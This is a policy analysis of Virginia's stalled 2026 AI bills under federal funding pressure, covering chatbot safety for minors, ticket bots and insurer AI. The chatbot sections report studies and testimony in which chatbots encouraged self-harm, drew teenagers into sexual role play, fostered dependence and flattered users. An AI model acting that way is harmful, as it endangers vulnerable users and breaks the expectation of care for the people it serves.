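One of the bills the group flagged was Hayes's own. He had wanted to stop bots from buying up concert tickets for resale. He got the idea after he and his wife tried and failed to buy floor seats for Frankie Beverly and Maze, then found the tickets on sale from other vendors. Eight days before Trump signed the order, Pope reported in *How can Virginia crack down on AI ticket hoarders?* (2025) that Hayes planned to limit how many tickets a buyer could get at once.

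Alan Shark, a professor at George Mason University, doubted that a limit would work. He told Pope that companies could have their bots assume millions of identities, each buying a small block of tickets. Before the session, Hayes also spoke of a possible "Ban Bots Buys Act", which would bar AI from buying event tickets altogether, according to the Royal Examiner's *Virginia Lawmaker Wants Guardrails for Minors Interacting With Chatbots*.

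The bill that he filed on 13 January was much milder. The Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 825* (2026) contains no purchase limit and no ban on bots. Most of its new rules concern honest selling:

- Sellers would have had to show the total price, including fees, in the listing and at each step of the purchase.
- Resellers offering "speculative" tickets, which they did not yet have, would have had to say so and give refunds if they failed to get them in time.
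- Buyers would have received full refunds for counterfeit tickets, canceled events and tickets that did not match their description.

AI came up only in a study of the ticket market, which the attorney general's consumer protection staff would have completed by 1 December 2026. The study would have covered the use of AI or other automated systems to buy tickets and other states' attempts to restrict that use.

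This bill seems to have posed little threat to the BEAD money, because it called for a study and put no duties or restrictions on anyone for building or using AI. In March 2025, Trump had also signed a separate order telling the Federal Trade Commission to enforce the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, a 2016 federal law against bots that get around purchase limits. His administration would probably have had little reason to target even the outright ban that Hayes had talked about.

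The other two tests are not much better explanations. HB 825 would have changed Virginia's ticket resale law, not its privacy law. The Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) was inconclusive on cost. The department could not yet determine the cost of any extra staff time the attorney general's office might need for the study, but the bill did not need a budget amendment.

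Hayes told VPM News only that his AI bills, including the one on tickets, could not clear the three hurdles. Brad Kutner of Radio IQ asked him whether he had feared that the Trump administration would see the ticket bill as an encroachment. Hayes replied that the collaborative group had flagged the bill, so he struck it.

The House had sent the ticket bill to the Committee on Labor and Commerce, not to Hayes's committee. A Labor and Commerce subcommittee voted 7 to 0 on 12 February to recommend striking the bill, according to VPAP's *HB825* (2026). LegiList's *HB 825* (2026) gives the bill's final status, on the day after crossover, as "Left in Labor and Commerce". The bill died there, apparently without the full committee acting on the recommendation. The review could therefore reach AI-related bills that Hayes's committee did not control.

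The reviewers may have been thinking more of the publicity about bots than of the bill's text, or may have expected Hayes to add a ban later. He could also have tried to save the study by dropping the rest of the bill, as he did with his bill on outside verification of AI. Giving up his own bill makes Hayes look sincere, since a chairman who only wanted an excuse to stop other people's bills had no need to do that. But the episode also makes the review look too cautious. If a ticket bill with a few lines about studying AI was too risky, few bills with real duties for AI companies had much chance.

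### The dispute over whether to yield

Hayes argued for holding back because of the money and because many of the bills were premature and not "sound structurally in terms of technology", a judgment he based on 30 years in technology management. "We're not in the business of passing ideas. We're passing law," he told VPM News. But he said states had to address AI's harms because the federal government had not put forward a plan.

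The complaint about quality would have applied without the order, and Hayes had already urged restraint in September 2025. But committees often rewrite weak bills. If drafting had been the only problem, his committee could have tried to fix more of them with substitutes, although a short session leaves little time for technical work. Navya Annapareddy, a doctoral candidate in data science at the University of Virginia, told VPM News she expected bills to succeed if they clearly defined which uses of AI broke existing state law, or if they built toward a national standard.

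Hayes also told Kutner in May that the delay gave Virginia time to learn from other states, and that "being a leader doesn't mean you have to be first", according to WVTF's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026). This is reasonable up to a point, and legislatures often copy each other's laws. But the order applied to every state, so Virginia could learn from other states' AI laws only if their legislators took the risk that Hayes wanted to avoid.

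Salim lost patience with this approach. In an interview that Cardinal News published in May, he said legislators were moving too slowly and using the order as a "smoke screen" while JCOTS and other groups studied the bills. He would have passed the bills and made the administration respond. He thought the administration was already cutting Virginia's funding whatever the state did, and that the AI bills would not have affected the BEAD money. If they had, he said, the attorney general's office could have sued.

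Salim had been more sympathetic in February, just after Hayes's committee shelved his insurance bill. He told VPM News then that the "concerns are real" and blamed a federal government "who does not want us to do anything". The two remarks are compatible, since the threat could be real and still serve as an excuse. But by May the Commerce Department had missed its deadline and Virginia had lost nothing, so the threat looked weaker than it had when the committee voted.

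His point about suing is a good one legally, but a lawsuit could have held up the money for years. Hayes only had to show that a particular bill might cost the state money, so a vaguer federal threat could stop more bills.

Sen. Stella Pekarsky, a Democrat from Fairfax, took the funding threat seriously because it had helped to stop one of her own AI bills, but she told VPM News, "I don't think we can legislate from a position of fear." She also saw little point in waiting for federal rules, and told Kutner that she did not trust the Trump administration to regulate AI or large corporations.

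Sen. Bill Stanley, from the other party, reached a similar conclusion. "We make our own decisions for our children," he said after voting for a bill on children's chatbots, and he wanted Washington to stick to federal matters. Stanley represents part of Southside, a largely rural region of the kind broadband programs are meant to help, so losing the money could affect his own constituents.

The disagreement was partly between the two chambers. Salim, Pekarsky and Stanley all sat in the Senate, which had passed several of the bills that Hayes's committee then stopped. Del. Michelle Maldonado, a House member whose own chatbot bill failed, blamed Trump more than Hayes. She told the committee that the administration's treatment of states was "inappropriate" and "unfair", and spoke of the order's "chilling effect". She described the House's approach to VPM News as practical, given "the potential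 targeting of Virginia".

Kira Allmann, the chief policy analyst at JCOTS, used almost the same phrase months later in an interview with Hendrix (2026) for *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*. She said the threat to BEAD funding had "a dramatic chilling effect on AI legislation in the Commonwealth". She thought most, and probably all, of the session's AI bills had died or stalled because of concerns about the federal approach.

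Allmann was well placed to judge, as one of only two full-time staff members at JCOTS, the office the legislature sent several of the stalled bills to for study. But "probably all" goes too far. Legislators did pass some AI measures, and the votes were unanimous for an AI safety advisory board and for state programs against AI fraud. AI bills also failed often before the order. According to the Royal Examiner article, there were at least 20 in the 2025 session, and most failed or were vetoed. The order clearly discouraged legislation in 2026, but some of the stalled bills would have failed without it.

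In the same interview, Allmann said that lawmakers who wait for robust scientific evidence on a new technology can miss the moment to intervene, as she thought had happened with social media. She was talking about evidence on chatbots, not broadband money, but her warning also applies to Hayes's plan to let new technology and other states' laws "settle" first.

### Louisiana, Washington and Oregon

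Louisiana's legislators also backed down, but under more direct pressure. Sen. Jay Luneau's SB 246 would have set requirements for health insurers that use AI or automated decision systems. He told the Louisiana Illuminator that he shelved it because it might violate the order and "could jeopardize some funding" (*Louisiana scraps some, but not all, AI proposals after Trump threats*, 2026). LegiScan's *Legislative Research* (2026) records the bill's formal withdrawal from the Senate's files on 28 May. Business opposition may have contributed, since Luneau had already promised to amend the bill after the Louisiana Association of Business and Industry warned about compliance burdens.

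Five other legislators shelved bills, the Louisiana Illuminator found, for a total of seven out of nearly 20. Some said Gov. Jeff Landry's office had asked them to. Senate President Cameron Henry had spoken to the White House by phone twice about AI bills. Rep. Vincent Cox, a Republican, dropped a bill on employers' use of AI and another on AI copies of musicians' voices and likenesses after hearing from Landry's office. He said rural Louisiana needed the broadband money and he would not jeopardize it.

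Virginia's review was more of a guess about what the White House might do. Hayes did not mention any call from Washington about Virginia's bills, but he and his colleagues had seen the White House pressure Utah. Virginia also started earlier than Louisiana, where Cox said legislators "started to hear the grumblings" only after they had filed their bills.

The threat of losing BEAD money had stopped a state bill even before the order. In June 2025, California assemblywoman Tasha Boerner withdrew a bill that would have required internet providers to offer $15 plans after learning that it might put the state's allocation at risk, according to Broadband Breakfast. A price rule is much more closely related to a broadband program than an AI law is, but legislators in both Virginia and California gave up their bills before any court had decided whether the federal government could withhold the money.

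Louisiana still advanced some child-safety bills. By the end of March, the House had unanimously passed a ban on distributing AI-generated nude images of minors, and the Senate had unanimously passed two bills against using children's images to train AI to create sexual content. But the bills that legislators dropped included another child-safety measure, which would have limited chatbots' interactions with children.

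Washington and Oregon both passed this kind of chatbot law. Gov. Bob Ferguson signed Washington's House Bill 2225 on 24 March, according to Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026). The law covers chatbots that sustain a relationship with a user over repeated conversations, and exempts certain business and gaming bots, general virtual assistants and narrow educational tools. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human, and people can sue over violations.

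Ferguson signed a second AI law the same day. Large AI companies will have to make it possible to identify images, video and audio created or altered with their systems, for example through a watermark or data in the file. This applies only as far as it is "commercially and technically reasonable", and the companies must also offer detection tools (Axios, *Washington to require AI labels and set limits on chatbots*, 2026). Ferguson had asked legislators for the law to combat misinformation (Nickelsburg, *Washington passes new AI laws to crack down on misinformation, protect minors*, 2026). In Virginia, by contrast, the governor's staff were helping to screen bills for federal risk.

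Oregon's SB 1546 cleared both chambers on 5 March with almost no opposition, according to Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546*. Gov. Tina Kotek signed it on 31 March (BillSponsor, *Oregon Senate Bill 1546*, 2026). Chatbot operators must disclose that users are dealing with AI and have safeguards against suicide and self-harm, particularly for minors, according to the Oregon Governor's Office. Users can sue for $1,000 per violation. The definition of "operator" is broad enough to include a hospital system that offers patients a chatbot made by someone else.

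These laws put real duties on private companies. Oregon's legislators passed theirs before the Commerce Department's deadline and before the White House published its framework for Congress, so they knew no more than Hayes did about which laws the administration would punish. Party control doesn't explain the difference either, since Democrats held the legislature and the governorship in all three states.

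Washington and Oregon were not unusual. According to a National Conference of State Legislatures database cited in Allmann's slides, which are among the handouts for the May meeting of the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), 23 states had enacted 67 AI bills in 2026, and 26 more bills in 11 states were awaiting a governor's decision. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data privacy nonprofit, told the Associated Press that legislators had introduced more AI bills than in 2025. The AP story, published by ABC News as *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), also reported that the White House had said it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children or prevent fraud.

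That assurance seems to cover the Washington and Oregon chatbot laws and Hayes's ticket bill, but it did not bind NTIA. Both chatbot laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so the two states may have to enforce them before they know whether they will lose any BEAD money.

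## Bills on chatbots and children

Virginia's legislators considered two bills similar to the chatbot laws that Washington and Oregon enacted in March 2026. Del. Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat, introduced House Bill 635 on 13 January, and Sen. Tara Durant, a Republican, introduced Senate Bill 796 ten days later. In February, the House technology committee postponed HB 635 to 2027. SB 796 passed the Senate with one vote against it, but the same committee postponed it too in March.

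Both bills had influential support. BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Act* (2026) lists Hayes, the committee's chairman, as a co-sponsor of HB 635. Durant's bill had two Republican and two Democratic sponsors.

### What HB 635 would have required

HB 635 covered "companion chatbots". JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of both bills that the commission published in August, describes these as generative AI systems that simulate a lasting human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions and keeping up a personal dialogue. The bill exempted customer service bots and internal workplace tools. It set no minimum company size, so a startup with a few hundred users would have had the same duties as OpenAI.

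Companies could not have offered anyone under 18 a companion chatbot that could encourage self-harm, violence, drug use, eating disorders or illegal activity. The ban would also have covered companion chatbots that could hold sexually explicit conversations, provide therapy without professional supervision, or put agreement with the user ahead of the user's safety.

The word "capable" made this rule very strict. A chatbot generates its answers from probabilities, so its developers do not know in advance what it will say. They can make harmful answers rare but would struggle to prove that a chatbot could never give one. Read literally, HB 635 came close to banning companion chatbots for minors.

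Other rules would have protected users of all ages. Each companion chatbot would have had to display a permanent notice that it was not human, show pop-up reminders, detect expressions of suicidal thoughts, and refer those users to crisis services. Companies would have had to publish their safety test results and an anonymized catalog of harmful incidents. They would also have needed a parent's written consent to train a model on a minor's messages.

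Accounts of the bill differ. JCOTS says pop-ups would have appeared every 30 minutes and companies would have reported quarterly on matters such as mental health referrals. BillTrack50's computer-written summary lists pop-ups every 90 minutes and reports twice a year, and also mentions "age screens" that companies would have used to identify minors. The summary may describe a substitute that the subcommittee considered on 4 February. If so, Maldonado had already agreed to lighter duties for companies.

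HB 635 relied on the Virginia Consumer Protection Act for enforcement. That law lets the attorney general seek up to $2,500 for each willful violation and lets consumers sue for their losses.

### How SB 796 lost its rules for children

The first version of Durant's bill, the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 796* (2026), would have banned minors from using companion chatbots and required users to prove they were at least 18 before using one. It defined a companion chatbot as one designed or marketed to encourage an ongoing personal relationship with the user, for example as a friend or romantic partner. The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would impose a similar ban nationally.

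Operators could have checked ages with a driver's license, a bank account or another reliable method, but would have had to delete the data within 24 hours. If an operator failed to check and a minor then suffered serious harm from using the chatbot, the operator would have been "strictly liable", meaning the family would not have had to prove carelessness.

The first version also covered general-purpose chatbots with at least a million monthly users worldwide, if minors in Virginia were likely to use them. It required operators to watch for emotional dependence and suicidal thoughts, and barred them from designing features to help children hide their chatbot use from their parents.

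On 11 February the Senate's General Laws and Technology Committee replaced the ban with a system of parental permission. Under the committee's substitute, the Virginia General Assembly would have let anyone use a chatbot in a "limited-access mode" without an account or an age check. Five kinds of features would have stayed off in that mode:

- personalization based on a profile or earlier sessions;
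- messages that the chatbot or its operator sent first;
- long sessions that created an unreasonable risk of dependence or harm;
- simulated personal relationships; and
- explicit content.

Adults could have turned these on by verifying their age. Minors would have needed a parent's consent, and even with it could not have unlocked explicit content. If the chatbot showed a crisis message to a child under 16 with such an account, the operator would have had to notify the parent immediately.

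The substitute extended the bill to any chatbot operator with at least 500,000 monthly users, counted across all its chatbots and affiliates, and dropped strict liability. It also barred features designed to put engagement or revenue ahead of users' well-being. The committee approved it 14 to 0 with one abstention, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Companion Chatbots and Minors Act* (2026).

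Five days later the Senate rejected its committee's text and adopted a much shorter one from Durant. This floor substitute had no age checks, parental consent or limited-access mode, and it lacked the ban on putting engagement ahead of well-being. Durant kept the duties to detect dependence and suicidal thoughts, and added notices that the chatbot was not human. The bill was still called the Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Minors Act, but it no longer had any duties that applied only to minors.

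In one more change on 17 February, crossover day, senators replaced "glorifies or promotes" with "encourages, advocates for, or incites" in the definition of explicit content, as the Virginia General Assembly's final Senate text shows. This had no practical effect because none of the bill's remaining rules mentioned explicit content.

The Senate then passed SB 796 by 39 to 1, according to the Virginia House of Delegates. Lashrecse Aird, a Democrat, is the only senator missing from FastDemocracy's list of yes votes. A year earlier, the Senate had barely passed HB 2094, the vetoed bill on high-risk AI. News coverage lagged behind the rewrites. Axios' *Virginia lawmakers target teen AI chatbot use*, published the day of the vote, still described one advancing bill as restricting minors' access and requiring age verification.

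By then the two bills differed more than their titles suggested:

| | HB 635 | SB 796 as passed by the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Companion chatbots of any size | Most conversational chatbots, with the main duties limited to operators with 500,000 monthly users |
| Rules only for minors | No companion chatbots capable of listed harms; limits on training with minors' messages | None |
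| "Not human" notices | Permanent notice, with pop-ups every 30 minutes (JCOTS) or 90 minutes (BillTrack50) | Permanent notice, with pop-ups at login and every 30 minutes |
| Suicide and self-harm | Detection and referral to crisis services | Detection and a prominent crisis message |
| Emergency notification | None listed by JCOTS | Reasonable efforts within 24 hours if the operator learns of an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
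| Incident reports | Public and anonymized | Confidential, to the attorney general within 15 days |
| Civil penalties | Those in the consumer protection act | Up to $50,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |
| Private lawsuits | Yes, under the consumer protection act | Yes, with punitive damages for willful or reckless violations |

Both bills also required a pop-up when a user asked whether the chatbot was human or sought medical, legal, or other advice that normally requires a license.

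### The case for acting quickly

The House Technology and Innovation Subcommittee took up HB 635 on 4 February. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of technology, submitted a comment describing two cases behind the push for legislation (Virginia House of Delegates, *Public Comments for 02/04/2026 Communications, Technology and Innovation*, 2026). Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT for homework, talked to it about ending his life, and later died by suicide. A 15-year-old in New York attempted suicide after her mother blocked her access to Character.AI, where chatbots had drawn her into sexual role play.

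Common Sense Media argued that safeguards often look good when companies test them with a single question and answer but fail in long conversations. It also said that telling users a chatbot is not human does not stop them from becoming attached to it.

Common Sense Media reported that 72 percent of teenagers had used AI companions, which is higher than the 64 percent who told the Pew Research Center that they used any chatbot. The surveys evidently defined their terms differently, and Common Sense Media counted general-purpose chatbots as companions when people could use them for emotional support. In the Pew survey, only 9 percent of teenagers had used Character.AI. The 72 percent figure therefore shows that chatbot use is common among teenagers, but not that most of them use apps sold as artificial friends.

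A middle school teacher from Charlottesville wrote that many students had turned to self-harm during the isolation of the pandemic. She wanted legislators to stop chatbots from sounding human to children and taking the place of friends. HB 758, a related bill on the same agenda, would have barred chatbots with human-like features for minors and required age verification, according to a summary by VPAP (2026). A Fairfax County resident who commented on that bill pointed to advertisements for the companion app Nomi that promised "genuine personality" and a "passionate relationship".

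An alliance concerned about data centers in southwestern Virginia backed the chatbot bills because it hoped regulation would reduce demand for AI and thus for new data centers.

Parents also spoke at the hearing, according to Citizen Portal's *Virginia subcommittee carries bill on companion chatbots and minors after emotional testimony* (2026), an AI-written summary that needs some caution because it gets Maldonado's first name wrong. It reports that Emily Harrison, speaking for a parents' coalition, told legislators about a boy who died by suicide six months after he began talking to chatbots. Harrison founded the parents' group Virginia Unplugged and was still working with legislators on children's online safety in November, according to All Virginia News' *Virginia lawmakers consider digital protections for children as app store accountability debate* (2026).

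### Objections to the definitions, monitoring and lawsuits

The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, called HB 635 "overbroad and inflexible" and said it would undermine privacy. Industry criticism was more detailed by the time the House committee considered SB 796 on 2 March. The Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for 03/02/2026 Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2026) includes statements from two trade groups, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA).

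CCIA and SIIA both thought SB 796 covered too much. CCIA said it would reach "virtually every AI assistant" in Virginia, including customer service and educational tools. SIIA wanted it limited to companion chatbots, with an exemption for educational software. They were right that Durant's rewrite had broadened the bill, since its definition of a chatbot fit any popular assistant that could hold a conversation. But the bill exempted chatbots used solely for customer service from its main duties.

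The bill was inconsistent about whom it covered. Its main duties applied to a "covered entity", which excluded smaller companies and customer service bots, while its notice requirements applied to every "operator". A shop's customer service bot might therefore have had to show a pop-up notice every half hour, even though the bill set penalties only for covered entities.

The Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit that supported parts of the bill, raised other practical problems. It asked how a smart speaker or a toy without a screen could display a pop-up, and why Virginia had chosen 30 minutes when California's law used three hours. It also asked whether SB 796 was supposed to give minors any separate protection.

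The duty to detect emotional dependence drew the most serious privacy objection. SIIA warned that companies would have to track users' conversations, tone and behavior over time, turning chatbots into "state-mandated psychological surveillance tools". CCIA expected companies to store private conversations indefinitely.

The bill required only "reasonable systems and processes", not indefinite storage. But it defined dependence to include patterns of use suggesting that a user was substituting a chatbot for human relationships, and a company could hardly notice such a pattern without keeping some record of earlier conversations. The privacy objection to crisis messages is much weaker, because a chatbot can respond to a suicidal statement without building a profile of the user. According to JCOTS, OpenAI says it already scans for signs of severe distress.

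The duty to notify emergency services was also contentious. The Family Online Safety Institute supported a quick response but worried that a call to the authorities could endanger survivors of domestic violence and LGBTQ+ young people. A hotline might sometimes serve them better. SB 796 limited notification to imminent risks of death or serious physical injury, and companies could rely on information they already had or could get by asking the user. The limit would have prevented many unnecessary calls, but a call in a real emergency could still have harmed the user.

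The trade groups' complaints about lawsuits were partly out of date, because both objected to strict liability, which the Senate committee had removed three weeks earlier. SIIA also said the bill had a "no-causation standard", but people could sue only if a violation had harmed them, and could win punitive damages only for willful, reckless or grossly negligent conduct. The attorney general, however, could seek penalties without showing harm. A company that broke one rule for 30 days could have faced a penalty of up to $1.5 million, even if the rule was as vague as one requiring "reasonable steps" to reduce dependence.

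HB 635 had raised the same issue in a milder form. According to Citizen Portal, a speaker for the Northern Virginia Technology Council said that private lawsuits would burden companies and make them overcautious. Maldonado replied that parents needed a way to get redress if the attorney general declined to sue.

Mothers Against Media Addiction, a parents' group, urged the House committee to pass SB 796. It said legislators had let children adopt social media before checking that it was safe and should not do the same with AI. SIIA asked for a pause so that legislators could study the bill after the session.

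### The committee's two postponements

On 4 February the subcommittee recommended by voice vote to continue HB 635 to 2027, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Act* (2026). The full committee did so on 9 February, according to PolicyRisk. Both were voice votes, so there is no list of who supported the delay.

Citizen Portal reports that Maldonado told the subcommittee she had vetted the bill with the attorney general's office and written the substitute to fit the order's exemptions. The official history records the substitute and the postponement but not her remarks. Her remarks are consistent with her comment to VPM News that the child-safety exemption probably protected her bill.

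SB 796 came closer to passing. On 2 March the committee received another substitute, which would have let the attorney general demand information from companies before suing them and recover the state's legal costs. It would also have exempted chatbots that businesses used "primarily" for customer service, rather than only those used "solely" for it. The substitute kept the private lawsuits and daily penalties.

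The committee instead continued SB 796 to 2027 by voice vote that day. The new draft suggests that someone still hoped to pass the bill, or at least improve it before the delay. Recovering legal costs would also have helped the bill pass Hayes's cost test. But the main objections to SB 796 remained, and the committee had only a week left to finish work on bills.

None of the four groups mentioned the order or BEAD in their published statements on SB 796. Kira Allmann of JCOTS, however, told Hendrix that both chatbot bills were among those the order had held back. The order may have contributed, but the technical objections could have justified a delay by themselves, particularly for SB 796.

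### Utah's letter from the White House

The order's child-safety exemption applied only to Trump's proposal for a federal law, and the White House soon gave Virginia's legislators a more concrete reason not to rely on the exemption.

In Utah, Republican Rep. Doug Fiefia sponsored HB 286, which would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to publish plans for public safety and for protecting children. It would also have protected employees who reported dangers. On 12 February the White House sent Utah legislators a letter calling the bill "unfixable". The legislature ended its session in March without passing it.

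Maldonado cited Utah's experience when she defended the House's caution. Republicans controlled Utah's government, and if the White House would oppose one of their bills on AI and child safety, a state run by Democrats had little reason to expect better treatment. The word "unfixable" also suggested that a sponsor might not get to negotiate.

The letter is limited evidence of what would have happened to Virginia's chatbot bills. HB 286 imposed broad safety duties on developers, and the White House may have objected to those rather than to its child-protection plans. Virginia's own bills on AI developers were more similar to HB 286 than its chatbot bills were. Washington and Oregon enacted their chatbot laws after the letter.

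Hayes's committee postponed HB 635 three days before the letter, so the letter cannot have influenced that decision. It may have influenced the decision on SB 796, which came 18 days later, although 39 senators voted for that bill in the meantime.

Durant's rewrite had also made SB 796 harder to defend as a child-safety law and a worse fit for the order's exemption. The Senate had removed the age checks that many companies disliked, and its bill gave adults and children the same protections, while HB 635 had real restrictions for minors. A federal official could have made a good argument that SB 796 was a general regulation of chatbots.

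### What JCOTS learned about chatbots

Legislators sent both bills to JCOTS, which received a letter asking it to study eight bills from the session, according to a JCOTS presentation. The commission received Allmann's report at its 5 August meeting (JCOTS 2026). By then, 16 states had enacted chatbot laws that year, and 10 of those laws had specific provisions for minors. Allmann wrote that several states had focused on minors because of the order's exemption.

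Her main finding on definitions was that people form attachments to chatbots whatever companies call them, which supported a broad bill. In a British survey of teenagers who used AI companions, 78 percent named ChatGPT as their preferred one. A law limited to apps sold as companions would therefore miss much of the behavior that worried legislators.

Distinguishing companion chatbots from general-purpose ones can still be useful. In one study, researchers posing as adolescents in crisis tested 25 chatbots. General-purpose chatbots responded appropriately more than 80 percent of the time, compared with about 22 percent for companion chatbots. This supports some extra rules for companion apps, even if a law also covers ChatGPT.

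Long conversations were a particular concern. Some studies suggest that they make delusions more likely and can cause a chatbot's safeguards to fail. In a six-month study based on interviews and similar methods, people often started with a practical task and drifted into more intimate conversation, and some became dependent or isolated.

Another study examined more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that long-term chatbot use had seriously harmed them. When they disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in only 56 percent of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10 percent. Because the researchers chose people who reported harm, these figures don't measure how often chatbots respond this way to ordinary users.

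Human-like design may deepen attachment. Chatbots refer to themselves as "I", express simulated feelings and keep a consistent personality. Some respond to a goodbye with "I'll miss you". Many also tend to agree with users, even when the users are wrong. In an experiment with 3,000 people, those who talked to an overly agreeable chatbot later reported that human interaction took more effort and was less satisfying.

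Allmann cautioned that most of the studies were small or short and could not show that a particular design feature caused harm across the population. Some small studies also found reductions in loneliness, depression or anxiety among chatbot users over days or weeks. Nearly 40 percent of teenagers who used AI companions said they had applied social skills in real life that they had practiced with a chatbot. A ban like the one Durant first proposed would have removed these benefits along with the risks.

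She still recommended legislation because some users had suffered extreme harm and companies held much of the information researchers needed to understand why. In her view, voluntary safeguards were not enough, though they showed that some protections were technically possible. Character.AI had already ended open-ended conversations for minors in 2025.

### Doubts about notices and age checks

Both Virginia bills relied heavily on reminders that a chatbot was not human. Allmann told Hendrix that such notices might not work well, because many users already know they are talking to a machine. A pop-up during an emotional conversation could distress someone and contribute to the harm it was meant to prevent.

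Her report recommends a permanent on-screen notice, which would not interrupt users, and a reminder every two hours to take a break. The reminder would interrupt them less often than the Senate's pop-up every 30 minutes, but there is little evidence that two hours is the right interval.

Age checks can lead companies to collect more data about the children a law is meant to protect, because estimating a user's age may require face scans, identity documents or records of the user's behavior. Children can also get around the checks. Pilyoung Kim, who directs a research center on AI and children, told Axios that she got past OpenAI's parental controls by opening a new account with an older age.

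Allmann preferred to make chatbots safer for everyone. She compared this to a sloped curb, which helps both people in wheelchairs and parents with strollers. Her approach makes sense for crisis messages, which adults need too. It works less well for sexual or romantic conversation, which adults can reasonably want but legislators would not allow for children.

The report proposes that chatbots, by default, exclude romantic and sexual conversation and limit agreeableness and human-like behavior. Users would need an account to change these settings. Accounts for minors would keep the intimate features off, use the strictest privacy settings and give parents control over any changes. The report does not endorse a particular age-verification method, so it leaves open how a company would discover that a child had opened an adult account.

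Several other recommendations resemble the failed bills. Companies would need crisis protocols and a clear way for users to report harmful conversations. They could not let a chatbot pose as a licensed professional. They would file risk assessments and incident reports with state health agencies, and the attorney general could investigate and impose penalties. The options do not include private lawsuits, which had drawn some of the strongest industry opposition. JCOTS would review the law's results after a year.

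JCOTS acknowledges that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee AI companies. Under the plan, the state's mental health department would receive much of the new information and would need staff who could judge the quality of a chatbot's risk assessment. That need could make it harder for a new bill to meet Hayes's test on cost.

In October the commission approved priorities for regulating chatbots, focusing on child safety, parental controls and mental health risks (Thompson, 2026, *Virginia lawmakers hope to change the way we chat with AI bots*). Parental controls were a substantial part of the Senate committee's version of SB 796, which the full Senate had rejected in February.

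## Bills on AI in health insurance and mental health care

The House technology committee also stopped two Senate bills on AI in health care. It postponed SB 586, on health insurers, on 23 February and SB 269, on therapy, a week later. One of its subcommittees had already tabled HB 668, the House version of the therapy bill. Hayes publicly linked SB 586 to the broadband money, but the House recorded no reason for stopping either therapy bill.

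### What SB 586 would have required

Health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary. Virginia law calls such a refusal an "adverse determination". Sen. Saddam Salim wanted to limit AI's role in these decisions.

The original version of the Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 586* (2026) would have barred insurers from relying exclusively on AI or "automated decision tools" to deny, reduce or alter coverage for medically necessary care. A doctor or other licensed professional in the appropriate specialty would have had to review each adverse determination, with the authority to reverse it and no incentive to confirm it.

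Insurers would also have had to:

- disclose publicly how they used AI to manage claims, including the algorithms, the data and the resulting decisions;
- give the State Corporation Commission, which regulates insurance in Virginia, any documents and software it needed for enforcement;
- keep records of AI decisions for at least five years; and
- tell patients and health care providers when they had used AI to issue an adverse determination, and offer a clear way to appeal.

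Patients could have sued insurers that broke the rules on human review. The commission could have imposed penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, restricted an insurer's use of AI, ordered compensation, or suspended or revoked its license.

The disclosure rules did not apply to Medicare, Medicaid or several other government programs. They also would not have applied to many large employers' plans, because federal law largely exempts employers from state insurance regulation when they pay their workers' medical claims themselves.

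### The Senate removed the ban

A Senate committee heard the bill on 26 January. The available account, Citizen Portal's *Senate panel debates SB 586 on insurer AI* (2026), is an AI-written summary that gets Salim's name wrong. It reports that a doctor from the Virginia Society of Rheumatology strongly favored human involvement in appeals and described a national pattern of AI-led denials that delayed care. It mentions no testimony from patient groups.

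Doug Gray of the Virginia Association of Health Plans, which represents insurers, told the committee, "We do not make decisions solely on the basis of AI." He objected to the private lawsuits and the broad definitions, and said the state's Bureau of Insurance, a division of the commission, already supervised insurers' conduct. The bureau's staff said that insurers generally had people review denials, and that insurers had to obey the law whatever technology they used.

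If Gray was right, the ban would have changed little for insurers. But "not solely" could also mean that an employee approves the software's recommendations in a few seconds. Salim's bill partly addressed this by requiring a qualified reviewer with no stake in the result, although it did not specify how thorough the review had to be.

On 2 February the committee replaced the bill with a version that dropped the ban on relying exclusively on AI, the specialist review, the patients' right to sue and the $50,000 penalties. Insurers would still have had to disclose their use of AI, but to the bureau, and to keep records, but for three years instead of five. They would still have had to tell patients and providers about AI's role in a denial.

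The committee approved this version 9 to 6, according to PolicyRisk. The Senate passed it 22 to 18 on 6 February, reconsidered, and passed it again the same day by 23 to 16.

The substitute had drafting problems of its own, which legislators could have fixed with a few amendments. It required insurers to "publicly disclose" their use of AI "to the Bureau", which left unclear whether the public would see the information. The committee also put the new duties in a law on contracts between insurers and health care providers. That law already lets providers sue over violations that cost them money, so insurers would still have faced some lawsuits. But it expressly lets the commission check insurers' day-to-day compliance only with certain rules on paying claims, which did not include the AI duties.

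### An example of a denied claim

Suppose a patient has an MRI scan. The insurer's software concludes that the scan was not medically necessary, and the insurer refuses to pay.

Under Virginia law in early 2026, an insurer had 40 days to pay a claim unless it had a specific, reasonable ground for disputing it. If the insurer had approved a service in advance, such as a scan, it generally had to pay. If it denied coverage, the patient could appeal to the insurer and then ask for a review by an independent organization.

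The Virginia Bureau of Insurance's *Administrative Letter 2024-01* (2024) told insurers that these laws applied regardless of the tools they used. The bureau expected each insurer to have a written program for managing AI, including a way to notify affected consumers that it was using AI. The bureau could also ask for records about the software. The letter treated human involvement as one factor in deciding how strict an insurer's controls should be, but it did not require a doctor to review every denial.

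Under Salim's original bill, a qualified clinician would have had to review the insurer's refusal, and the insurer would have had to disclose that it had used AI. The patient could then have immediately requested an expedited outside review, which Virginia normally reserves for urgent cases. If no clinician had reviewed the refusal, the patient could have sued.

Under the version the Senate passed, the patient would have learned about the AI and how to appeal, but the bill no longer guaranteed that a person had reviewed the decision.

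### The hearing on 23 February

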